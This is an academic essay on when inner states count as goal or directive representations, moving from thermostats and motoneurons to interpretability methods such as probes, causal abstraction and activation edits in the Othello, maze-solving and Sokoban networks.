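Ward argues that the usual answers to Ramsey's demand for a job description fit only descriptive states. One answer is that a representation tracks something in the world, but a goal needn't track anything. Another is that a system must be able to enter the state when the thing it represents is absent, as when someone imagines a bagel, or under different conditions, as when she sees the bagel in a different light. That requirement is sensible for a perception but hard to apply to a state that is supposed to bring something about.

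Ward introduced the term "trigger" for the directive counterpart of a receptor. One of her examples is the motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. Its firing makes the muscle contract, but she denies that the firing represents the command "contract". Another, from Price's *Functions in Mind* (2001), is the heart. Its contractions make the blood carry oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to call them an order to the blood. By contrast, we ordinarily treat blueprints and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner as instructions. Ward adds the ultraviolet markings on flowers that guide insects to the nectar.

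Her answer is that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. She reasons that calling a state a representation should help to explain something. If a state always causes the same movement, we can explain the movement by describing its causes. But if a state leads the system to the same outcome through movements that vary with the circumstances, it helps to say that the state represents the outcome.

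For example, activity in the premotor cortex, a brain region that helps to prepare movements, can make a monkey grasp with different combinations of fingers, depending on the shape of the object and the starting position of its hand. Someone who needs one more ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. Both the premotor state and the intention to get the ingredient pass Ward's test, but a state can pass the test without taking part in reasoning. *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* argues that motor representations can represent outcomes, as intentions do, but can't be premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. A person can reason from her intention to cook dinner, but not from the state of her premotor cortex.

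A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, helps people keep their balance while they throw a ball. But it does the same for many other actions, so its balancing activity doesn't represent "throw the ball".

The state also need not have caused different behaviours in the past. Suppose a state in someone's brain has always made her grasp in the same way, but would make her use other fingers if she lost one, or move her arm differently if something blocked its path. Ward thinks this is enough and calls the property decouplability, meaning that the state does not depend on any particular behaviour to bring about the outcome.

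The motoneuron fails the test because it can make the muscle contract only by releasing a chemical where it meets the muscle, and the heart fails because it can circulate the blood only by contracting. Ward thinks the governor fails too, because its arms can open the valve only by moving the linkage. She takes this to support van Gelder, but it doesn't answer Bechtel, who thinks the arms represent the engine's speed. Her test is about whether the arms represent what the valve should do, and they could represent the speed without doing that.

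### Applying the test to the thermostat

The stored 20 makes a specific contribution. When it is 2 degrees outside, changing the 20 to 26 raises the room's temperature from 17 to 22 degrees. It is harder to say whether the 20 could have its effect through different behaviours, because the thermostat controls only a heater. If running the heater is a single behaviour, then the 20 fails Ward's test for being a representation, as the motoneuron's firing does.

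Suppose the owner now connects an air conditioner, which comes on when the error is negative, and a motor that closes the shutters if the heater fails. The same 20 can then lead to three different behaviours, each of which brings the room closer to 20 degrees than it would otherwise be. It therefore passes Ward's test, which is about what a state does in a system. The owner has changed what the 20 can do without changing the number or the subtraction.

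But even the original thermostat does something that a mere trigger does not. We can compare it with a switch that runs the heater at a constant 1,500 watts:

| Outside | Heating with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1,500 watts | 17° | 17° |
| 8° | 1,000 watts | 18° | 23° |
| 14° | 500 watts | 19° | 29° |

When it is 12 degrees warmer outside, the room with the switch is also 12 degrees warmer, but the room with the thermostat is only 2 degrees warmer. The stored setting of 20 degrees stays the same, and the heating changes with the weather. Ward thinks representations help to explain this kind of constancy under varying conditions. She counts a bee's dance as a directive representation because the bees that follow it fly differently in different winds and still reach the same place. If adjusting a flight to the wind produces different behaviours,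 it is hard to see why adjusting a heater to the weather does not.

### Price's alternative

Price holds that the content of a state depends both on the information it is supposed to carry and on how the system uses it. According to Ward, Price also thinks that we should ascribe a goal only if doing so shows why a behaviour was appropriate. People raise an arm to wave to a friend or to shield their eyes from the sun, so we can't make sense of a particular movement until we know which goal it served. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so we can explain it by that function without supposing that the heart represents a goal.

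On one reading, Price's test is whether a behaviour serves different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that this ignores what goes on inside the system. A bacterium may use its flagellum, a whip-like tail, to escape danger at one time and reach food at another, but the mechanism that moves the tail could still be too simple to represent anything. She therefore considers another reading, on which different inner states must cause the behaviour on different occasions, and its function must depend on which state caused it. Bee dances pass this test too, because dances for two different places can produce the same movement in different winds.

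Suppose a navigation system always guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate. Price sees no need for the animal to represent this goal, because it is the only one the system serves. Ward disagrees. If a single inner state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air, always towards its birthplace, she thinks we can explain how it gets home by saying that this state represents what the animal is to do.

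The two tests can give opposite results for thermostats. A thermostat with a dial and only a heater runs the heater at the same power when the dial is at 20 and the room at 17 as when the dial is at 22 and the room at 19. The heating serves a different goal each time, so the stored number seems to pass Price's test on the second reading, but it fails Ward's if heating is a single behaviour. A thermostat with both a heater and an air conditioner, but permanently set to 20, is like the animal that always returns to its birthplace. It passes Ward's test but not Price's.

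Ward's test seems better for deciding whether a particular state is a goal, because the stored 20 works the same way whether or not the thermostat could have stored 22 instead. Price's test helps explain why a system would store its goal in a separate state, which the robot that delivers to only one room doesn't need to do. The two views may be closer than these cases suggest. Ward quotes Price as saying that a system with goals must be able to select a physical response that suits the circumstances, which is nearly Ward's own requirement.

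### Commands that leave no choice

Some philosophers who study signalling games seem to hold the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to one action. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, traces the idea to David Lewis, who distinguished commands from statements by whether the sender or the hearer has to deliberate. In Simon Huttegger's 2007 model, an animal that sees a bird of prey works out what to do and gives a call that sends the hearer straight into a bush. This call is a command because the hearer acts on it without deliberating. If the predator is not an immediate threat, the caller only reports it, and the hearer has time to look for a tall, sturdy tree.

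Kevin Zollman objected that an observer of this model could learn from either call both what the danger was and what the hearer would do. He thought a pure command should reveal only the action, and a pure statement only the situation. In his own model, a sender addresses two receivers who must do different things. Suppose a captain sees whether the wind is coming from the left or the right, and this determines which of two sailors has to pull a rope and which has to let go. If the captain shouts "left" to both, an onlooker who hears only that word learns the wind's direction, but not whether a given sailor will pull. If he shouts "pull" to one and "let go" to the other, an onlooker who hears only "pull" learns what the sailor being addressed will do, but not where the wind is coming from.

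By Ward's test, a command that could produce only one movement would be a trigger. She replies that these models assume that signals are representations and only classify them as describing or directing. If a tight tie to an action were enough to make something a directive representation, every heartbeat would count as a command to the blood to carry oxygen. She also suggests that the views are compatible if the signal is tied to a more distant result than the movement itself. For example, the command "pull" may always lead to a tight rope, even though the sailor can pull with one hand or two.

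Flexibility alone doesn't distinguish goals from beliefs, because Millikan's umbrella belief can also lead to many different actions. Ward can answer that the actions a goal produces all tend towards the same outcome, while those that a belief helps to produce do not. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, points out a harder problem. We don't know what determines whether a representation instructs its consumer to perform an action or describes that action as having a certain value. The thermostat's 20 could mean "bring the room to 20 degrees" or "20 degrees is the best temperature", and the heating would be the same. Ward's test can't distinguish these readings, because its result would be the same for both.

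### How many ways can a muscle contract?

Ward's test depends on how we count behaviours, and if we divide them finely enough, any trigger counts as a representation. Suppose a motoneuron meets its muscle at ten junctions, and the muscle contracts whenever the neuron releases its chemical at six or more of them. The neuron can then make the muscle contract through 386 different sets of junctions. If using each set is a different behaviour, the neuron's firing is decouplable from all of them and so represents the command "contract". Similarly, one could say that beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different ways for the heart to circulate the blood.

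Ward observes that theories of perception have the same difficulty. Some require that different sensory stimulation can produce the same perceptual state, but moving an object a millimetre farther away already changes the stimulation slightly. The comparison shows that the problem isn't unique to her account, but doesn't solve it.

One of her replies is that the scientist's question determines which differences matter. Physiologists usually don't care which junctions release the chemical, so for them the neuron has only one way to make the muscle contract. Ward admits that the same state could then be a representation in one context and not in another. In myasthenia gravis, for example, the immune system damages the junctions between nerves and muscles. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's muscle still contracts has good reason to distinguish the junctions that still work from those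 that don't. For that doctor, the neuron's firing would become a representation. Egan might accept this, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a machine really stores a goal, because the answer would depend on why they were asking.

### Bringing the consumer back

Ward's other reply is that two behaviours differ only if a consumer of the state treats them differently. If the muscle contracts in the same way whichever junctions are active, the 386 ways count as one behaviour, as she wants. She does not develop the reply because she sees two dangers in it. First, it still needs an account of which differences in the consumer's response matter, and if that account appeals to the consumer's functions, we need a way to count functions instead of behaviours. Second, the reply may be circular, because it could use the sameness of the consumer's responses both to count behaviours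 and to show that the state is decouplable from them.

Grasping illustrates the second danger. A monkey can pick up a nut with two fingers or with four. The premotor state is decouplable only if these are two behaviours with the same outcome, a nut in the hand. But suppose the consumer is whatever comes next, such as the mechanism that brings the nut to the mouth. If that mechanism responds in the same way to both grips, they count as one behaviour, and the monkey is no more flexible than the muscle. Ward also mentions the idea that a consumer must treat a state as a representation, which is more obviously circular.

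Both circles disappear if we look for the consumer between the stored state and the behaviour. Let d be the stored number in the thermostat, c the reading and b the heating. Then

b = 500 × (d − c)

for any reading below d. The subtraction is the consumer. Two levels of heating count as different behaviours if it produces them in response to different readings while d stays the same. Whether they have the same outcome is a separate matter, which we can settle by measuring the temperature of the room. Neither step mentions representation. The consumer also doesn't need to have the special job of using d, so Shea could accept this version of the test.

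By this standard, the motoneuron's firing is still a trigger, because although the active junctions may vary, nothing selects them to suit the circumstances. The governor also fails, because each angle of its arms goes with one valve position whatever the circumstances. The premotor state meets the standard, because later stages adjust the fingers to the object while the state stays the same. The heart is harder to exclude than Ward suggests. Blood vessels widen in whichever muscles are working, so the same beat can send blood to different places as the body needs it. She could answer that the beat makes no specific contribution to this outcome, because changing it alters how much blood flows but not where.

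The thermostat passes even if it has only a heater. Ward may not welcome this, because she wants scientists to ascribe directive representations much more sparingly than they do. But it seems better to accept the thermostat than to make the verdict depend on whether it has a second device. Its goal is about as simple as a goal can be, since its consumer uses one reading to adjust one quantity. The person who needs an ingredient for dinner can consider shop hours, neighbours and money, and can think of another plan if one fails.

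The same test distinguishes the delivery robot with a table from the one with a map and a register. Each entry in the table sends the robot through one door from one room, so it is a trigger. A 7 in the register sends the robot through different doors from different rooms. If someone locks a door and the robot can delete that door from its map, the same 7 sends it by another route. An experimenter who found a 7 in an unfamiliar robot could keep it fixed, lock a door on the usual route and see whether the robot still reached room 7. She could then change the 7 to an 8 and see whether the robot found its way around locked doors to room 8.

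## Testing whether a neural network uses what it encodes

The experimenter can change the robot's 7 to an 8 because she knows which register to look in and how the robot writes numbers. With a trained neural network, she knows neither. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights adjusted during training, and passes on a new list. These numbers, called activations, carry no labels. She first has to find activations that might encode a room number, and then find out whether the network uses them.

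### Three senses of "represents"

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things researchers may mean when they say an inner state represents something. In the weakest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. In the second sense, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. In the third, the system must actually use the state, so that changing it can change what happens downstream.

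Signals leaving the retina carry enough information to tell a cat from a dog, but the brain needs many more stages of processing to extract it. Researchers often count information as usable if it is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activity can recover it. A unit in an artificial network does little more than compute such a sum, so the next layer could read information in this form directly. Whether information is usable still depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is usable only to someone with the key.

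Suppose a monkey watches a field of moving dots and has to report their overall direction. Many parts of its nervous system carry potentially useful information about the direction of single dots or clusters. We can't learn from recordings alone which of these parts the monkey relies on. Baker and colleagues point out that the case for MT representing the direction of motion in the third sense depends on interventions like that of Salzman and his colleagues, who changed monkeys' reports by stimulating this area of the visual cortex. If the same stimulation in another area made no difference to the reports, that area would not represent the direction of motion in this sense, even if a scientist could easily read the direction from it.

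They don't rank the three senses, because each suits different research. An engineer comparing ways to compress images may need only the first. But only the third answers Ramsey's question about what a state does, and even that doesn't settle what the state means, as the dispute over the frog's prey signal shows.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple model trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that handles English and French. A researcher feeds it many sentences, records the activations of its first layer, and trains a probe to identify each sentence's language from those activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries information about the language in a form this probe can read.

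The probe should be small, because a powerful one might perform computations that the network never does. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, you probably can too, but a clever person's success doesn't show that you can. A child's failure is weaker evidence than a child's success, because the clues may still be good.

A successful probe may have detected something other than what the researcher was looking for. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose results Yetman reports, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the activations of the language model LLaMA. Accuracy was between 72 and 97 per cent, but it fell sharply when the statements were negated, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in general. Yetman replies that such activations still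 carry some information about truth. That is correct, but in the weak sense that the two are correlated, as a barometer reading is with the number of people holding umbrellas.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A probe can decode the right variable perfectly without showing that the network uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a network that performs a task psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and has to judge whether the shapes are alike in both pairs or different in both. A pair of squares matches a pair of stars because the shapes within each pair are alike, and a square with a circle matches a star with a moon because the shapes within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees have learned the task, but pigeons have not.

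The network's inputs x₁ and x₂ are the first pair, and x₃ and x₄ are the second. Each is 0 or 1. The first hidden layer, which lies between input and output, computes the differences within each pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer compares the results:

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂)
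k₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The output is

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes, they match in the same way", and anything above 0 means "no". For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values in each pair differ, so h₁ and h₃ are 1. Then k₁ and k₂ are 0, k₃ and k₄ are 1, and y is max(0, −1.98) = 0, which is the correct output.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell which input in the first pair is larger. The weighted sum h₁ − h₂ is 1 for (1, 0), −1 for (0, 1) and 0 if the inputs are equal, so the probe is right every time. But the network never uses this information, because h₁ and h₂ affect the second layer only through their sum. If she swaps their values, every later number stays the same. Another probe could read from h₁ + h₂ whether the first pair matches, and changing that sum changes the network's answer. Since the two probes are equally accurate, she can find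 out which variable the network uses only by intervening.

### Comparing a network with a circuit

An intervention that changes the answer shows that a state matters, but not that it has a particular role in a computation. Geiger and colleagues therefore compare the whole network with a simpler model that might explain it. Theirs is a circuit of three gates, each of which puts out 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. B₁ compares the first pair, B₂ compares the second, and C compares B₁ with B₂. They count the circuit as a causal abstraction of the network if it meets this condition:

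τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level one, the circuit. An intervention on the network, such as fixing h₁ and h₂ at certain values, is written i, and Lᵢ is the network after that intervention. Run means working out all the values in a system. The function τ translates the network's values into values for the circuit. The function ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the circuit, so H_ω(i) is the circuit after the corresponding intervention. The equation requires that, for every intervention in a chosen set, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the circuit and running that.

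In this case, τ sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂ and to 0 otherwise. It sets B₂ in the same way from h₃ and h₄, and it sets C to 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

Start with the input (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. Then run the network on an input that begins with (1, 0), copy the resulting values of h₁ and h₂ into the first run, and leave everything else alone:

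| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the swap | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network now answers no, although its input hasn't changed. The corresponding change to the circuit sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, so C becomes 0, which also means no. The network and the circuit agree for every combination of the 16 inputs and the four first pairs we could copy from. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the network itself produces the copied values.

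### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding, one of the three philosophers behind this example, proposed criteria for deciding when a language model's activations represent a property. Yetman and Geiger and colleagues both set them out:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses this information to perform a given task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property.

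In the small network, h₁ and h₂ meet all three criteria for representing whether the first pair matches. They carry that information, the swap shows that the network uses it, and after the swap they have the values for a mismatched pair even though the actual pair matches. The network then gives the wrong answer we would expect from that error.

Harding also considers that the same activations may carry several kinds of information. She says that after an intervention on one property, probes for other properties should give the same readings as before. The swap fails this check because it also changes what a probe reads from h₁ − h₂ about which input is larger. We can solve this by copying from an input that begins with (0, 1) instead. This reverses the sign of h₁ − h₂, but the output is again 0.01, so the output must depend on the mismatch.

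An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If a network stores the same information twice and either copy is enough, changing only one copy at a time will make it seem that neither matters. Yetman points out that researchers can run a network on the same input as often as they like, so they can test the copies separately and together. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, where stimulation often affects a whole region.

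Yetman rejects two parts of Harding's proposal. The first is that it ties representation to a single task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, which is a good reason to test a state on several tasks. The second is the criterion of misrepresentation. Yetman argues that someone may get around well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways, or badly with an accurate map that she reads upside down. These cases show that a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. But they don't show that a state can represent something without being able to misrepresent it, and the inaccurate map clearly does misrepresent the city.

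### When too many translations count

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as this one. When Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the matching task, they could not pair the circuit's variables with separate groups of units. They found a match after rotating the hidden layer's axes, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by individual units. In the small network, this would be like replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference. This is a modest step, since a later layer works with weighted sums anyway.

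More generous translations can make a circuit appear to use information that it only stores. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, which computes whether the first pair matches and stores the result as D₁, but never uses it. A separate part computes the answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs, so changing D₁ alone doesn't affect the answer. We can still call D₁ "B₁" and define B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. Under this translation, the second circuit implements the first, and B₁ meets all of Harding's criteria. But to "set B₁ to 0", an experimenter must fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire the other part so that it answers yes exactly when the second pair differs. The rewiring changes the answer, so the experimenter has introduced the use she was testing for.

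This is a small case of a general problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that its layers lose almost no information. Such a network would have every intermediate representation that any of those algorithms uses. Claims about what a network represents would be nearly empty, much as Searle thought claims about computation were.

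Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even such translations if we want only to explain how a system handles a fixed set of inputs. They ask for more if we want to predict what it will do with new ones. A child who really compares each pair of shapes and then compares the results should also succeed when arrows replace the shapes. Huang and others, using only linear translations, found that locating a variable inside a language model helped predict whether the model would answer correctly when, for example, a question about prices switched to another currency. Prediction seems a sensible test, because the idle D₁ would fail it. But it doesn't justify a general rule that translations must be linear, because some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, store sequences of symbols in a form that no linear translation can recover.

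### The Othello network

The best-known early test of these methods used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the GPT language models on millions of lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to make legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. They then retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in a test that included such games, so it can't just have memorised the games it was trained on.

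Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this does not show that the network works out the board. The list of moves determines the board, so a probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from activations that recorded only the moves. To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that they encoded a different one. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach.

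Li and colleagues had needed non-linear probes to read the board from the network, which suggested that the network encoded it in a complicated form. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work if they classify the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. A weighted sum of m and t can't reproduce their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network encodes the board in a simple form.

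Nanda and colleagues also flipped single discs from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations, and the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. But late in a game, the network often computes its move before it has computed the board state. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so it can predict a legal move without the board state. The network can therefore use its representation of the board at one stage of a game and not at another. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested networks on games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that networks that did well on existing tests could still have internal models that were not fully coherent. A successful edit to one square is good evidence that the network uses a representation of that square, but not that it has a complete and consistent model of the game.

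### The dispute over language models

Yetman argues that large language models must do more than recombine memorised text, which is all that critics have suggested they do. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired the codes and names in the examples at random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent, although it had probably never seen those pairings.

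Yetman doesn't think behaviour can settle the question, because someone who has to collect her children from an unfamiliar direction might use a map, try every road or just keep turning right. The case therefore also depends on interventions. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks this pattern probably counts as a representation. The experiment shows that the pattern can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the pattern's normal role, because the researchers set it far above its original value, whereas an interchange intervention copies a value from another run.

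Yetman leaves open whether such states are about the world or only about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take up this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, starting from Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of some models are nevertheless about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view, a state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think a model can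 meet these conditions without a body or images, and that having a body or images would not be enough to meet them.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that any such account is only another description in words, and that a description of grounding is not itself a connection to the world. This is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's description doesn't need to provide that connection, just as a theory of digestion doesn't need to digest food. Whether the models are grounded depends on whether they meet the two conditions.

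According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science with regard to content, use and the ability to misrepresent. Their view fits the way many engineers talk, since in machine learning almost any state between input and output counts as a representation. But it doesn't conflict with Yetman's view. An engineer may call a state a representation in Baker and colleagues' weakest sense, and that state may still meet stricter conditions that she has never thought about.

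Landau and Keren warn against moving from one sense to the other without noticing. Their main target is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of 2024. Its supporters found that as models improve, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, and inferred that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that such a match need not settle what any of the models' states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that much of the apparent match disappears after correcting for this. This result supports Landau and Keren's advice to look at how the parts of a model use one another's output.

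### Is the next layer a consumer?

Receiving an activation should not count as consuming the information in it, because then every state in a network would automatically have a consumer (the next layer) and the requirement would be trivial. In the small network, the second layer receives h₁ and h₂ but responds only to their sum, so it would count as consuming the information about which input is larger without using it. A better candidate for the consumer is the set of connections that respond to the sum, since their output depends on whether the first pair matches.

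In language models, later layers can often use the output of much earlier ones, so the consumer of a state may be several layers further on and spread over many layers. Baker and colleagues distinguish a state's effects on outward behaviour from its effects on other parts of the system. Effects on other parts can occur without any immediate change in behaviour, as when someone remembers a fact that she turns out not to need. But to find these effects, researchers have to assume some way of dividing the system into parts. Shea would see this as a reason to ask only how the state contributes to the whole network's task.

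Krakauer and Ramsey may still say that responding to a sum is only a causal link, like the one between a tap's sensor and its valve. But unlike the tap, the small network has a second layer that combines the states of the two pairs, so the same mismatch in the first pair leads to "no" if the second pair matches and to "yes" if it doesn't. We can predict each number from the weights alone, but to explain why the answers are correct, we have to say what the sums stand for. This is a very simple version of what Ramsey accepts in the case of the family tree.

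### Does training supply functions?

For Millikan, a consumer needs a proper function, but nobody designs the connections inside a language model one by one, and models don't reproduce during training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to provide proper functions, because it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the model's errors, much as selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this difference matters.

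A single connection shows why they may be right. Suppose a state s and a target y are each either 1 or −1, and the network predicts y by multiplying s by a weight w. A common training method reduces the average squared error by changing the weight at each step as follows:

new w = w + r × (average of s × y − w)

Here r sets the step size. If s and y agree in nine cases out of ten, the average of s × y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With r = 0.5 and a starting weight of 0, the weight rises to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and continues toward 0.8. If s and y agree only half the time, the average is 0 and the weight stays at 0. So s comes to affect the prediction because it carries information about y. Dretske said the same of the animal that learned to reach for a peanut, and the explanation holds whether or not the changes were random. In a real network, s also changes during training, which is a problem for Dretske's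 account but not for Shea's. Training doesn't turn every effect into a function. A weight that starts at a random value and never affects the error keeps that value, so its effects are more like side effects, such as the thumping of a heart.

It is harder to say what the functions are. In a model that has learned only to predict text, the states' effects reduced errors in predicting the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to this end, since a physics textbook is easier to predict if one represents some physics. This is plausible for many states, but not all. Suppose a state correlates both with whether a statement is true and with whether people often write it. When a statement is one but not the other, tracking what people often write is better for predicting ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) put particular weight on models that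 are trained further on human ratings. If raters reward true answers even when a popular mistake would be the more likely text, the state may acquire the function of tracking truth.

Interventions on the finished model can't show which of these functions a state has, because they reveal what the state does now, not why training gave it that role. A researcher could train two copies of the finished model, one on ratings that reward true answers and one on ratings that reward popular mistakes, and see in which copy the state keeps its influence.

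## What goal states do inside trained networks

Suppose the delivery robot has a register for the room number but no map. It stores a table of doors for each of the 50 destinations, and the number in the register selects which table it uses. An 8 in the register takes the robot to room 8 from wherever it is, so the number passes Ward's test, but the robot never compares two paths. The goal controls the wheels directly, because the goal and the robot's current position together determine the next move.

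A robot that follows learned habits gets stuck if someone locks a door, whereas a robot with a map and a planner finds another way. If researchers redirect a network by editing an inner state, they have evidence that something uses the state, but not that a planner does. They also have to rule out that the edit merely disturbed a learned habit, as a shove can make a walker turn left without changing where she wants to go.

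### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 15 layers and 3.5 million weights, and it chooses each move from a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

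In about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the cheese and the other destination, always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the network's choice 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps. An efficient planner would use only the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. This network seems more likely to choose the cheese when it is close in a straight line, even if the route is no shorter.

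About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Replacing even a perfect goal state wouldn't change the move in every maze, because two cheese locations can call for the same move. A measure that covered every square of 30 mazes gave a smaller contrast. The probabilities of the moves shifted by 1.26 per cent on average when the values came from a maze with the cheese at a random location, and by 0.88 per cent when the location was the same.

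They also changed a single activation out of 32,768, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for a given square, they took the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ of the t moves that lead straight to it and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The average over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move probabilities, not arrival rates. A network that made each of ten correct moves with probability 0.65 would go straight to the square only about 1 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

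Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels could also be descriptive, carrying information about the cheese's location to later layers. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the layer's activations, and the network often behaved as if someone had hidden the cheese. Adding the same difference did not make the network seek cheese more. These results would be expected if the edits changed what the network registers about the maze and not how strongly it is disposed to seek cheese. Millikan might call the channels' activity a pushmi-pullyu representation, because it both represents where the cheese is and directs the network there.

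The state has a consumer in the later layers, which combine the location with the layout of the walls. The same location leads to different moves in different mazes, so the state passes Ward's test, at least where the edits work. Mini and colleagues did not look for a planner, and a learned direct route could explain their results. If the edits merely disturbed the network, it would be hard to explain why it goes to the particular place the experimenter chose. Disturbance may explain some of the failures, since the network often headed for its old corner when the researchers tried to send it to the bottom right.

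### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A box in the wrong corner is stuck for good, so it helps to think ahead. In 2019 Guez and others introduced a network that plays the game well although its design includes no model of what each move leads to. It has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each laid out like the board.

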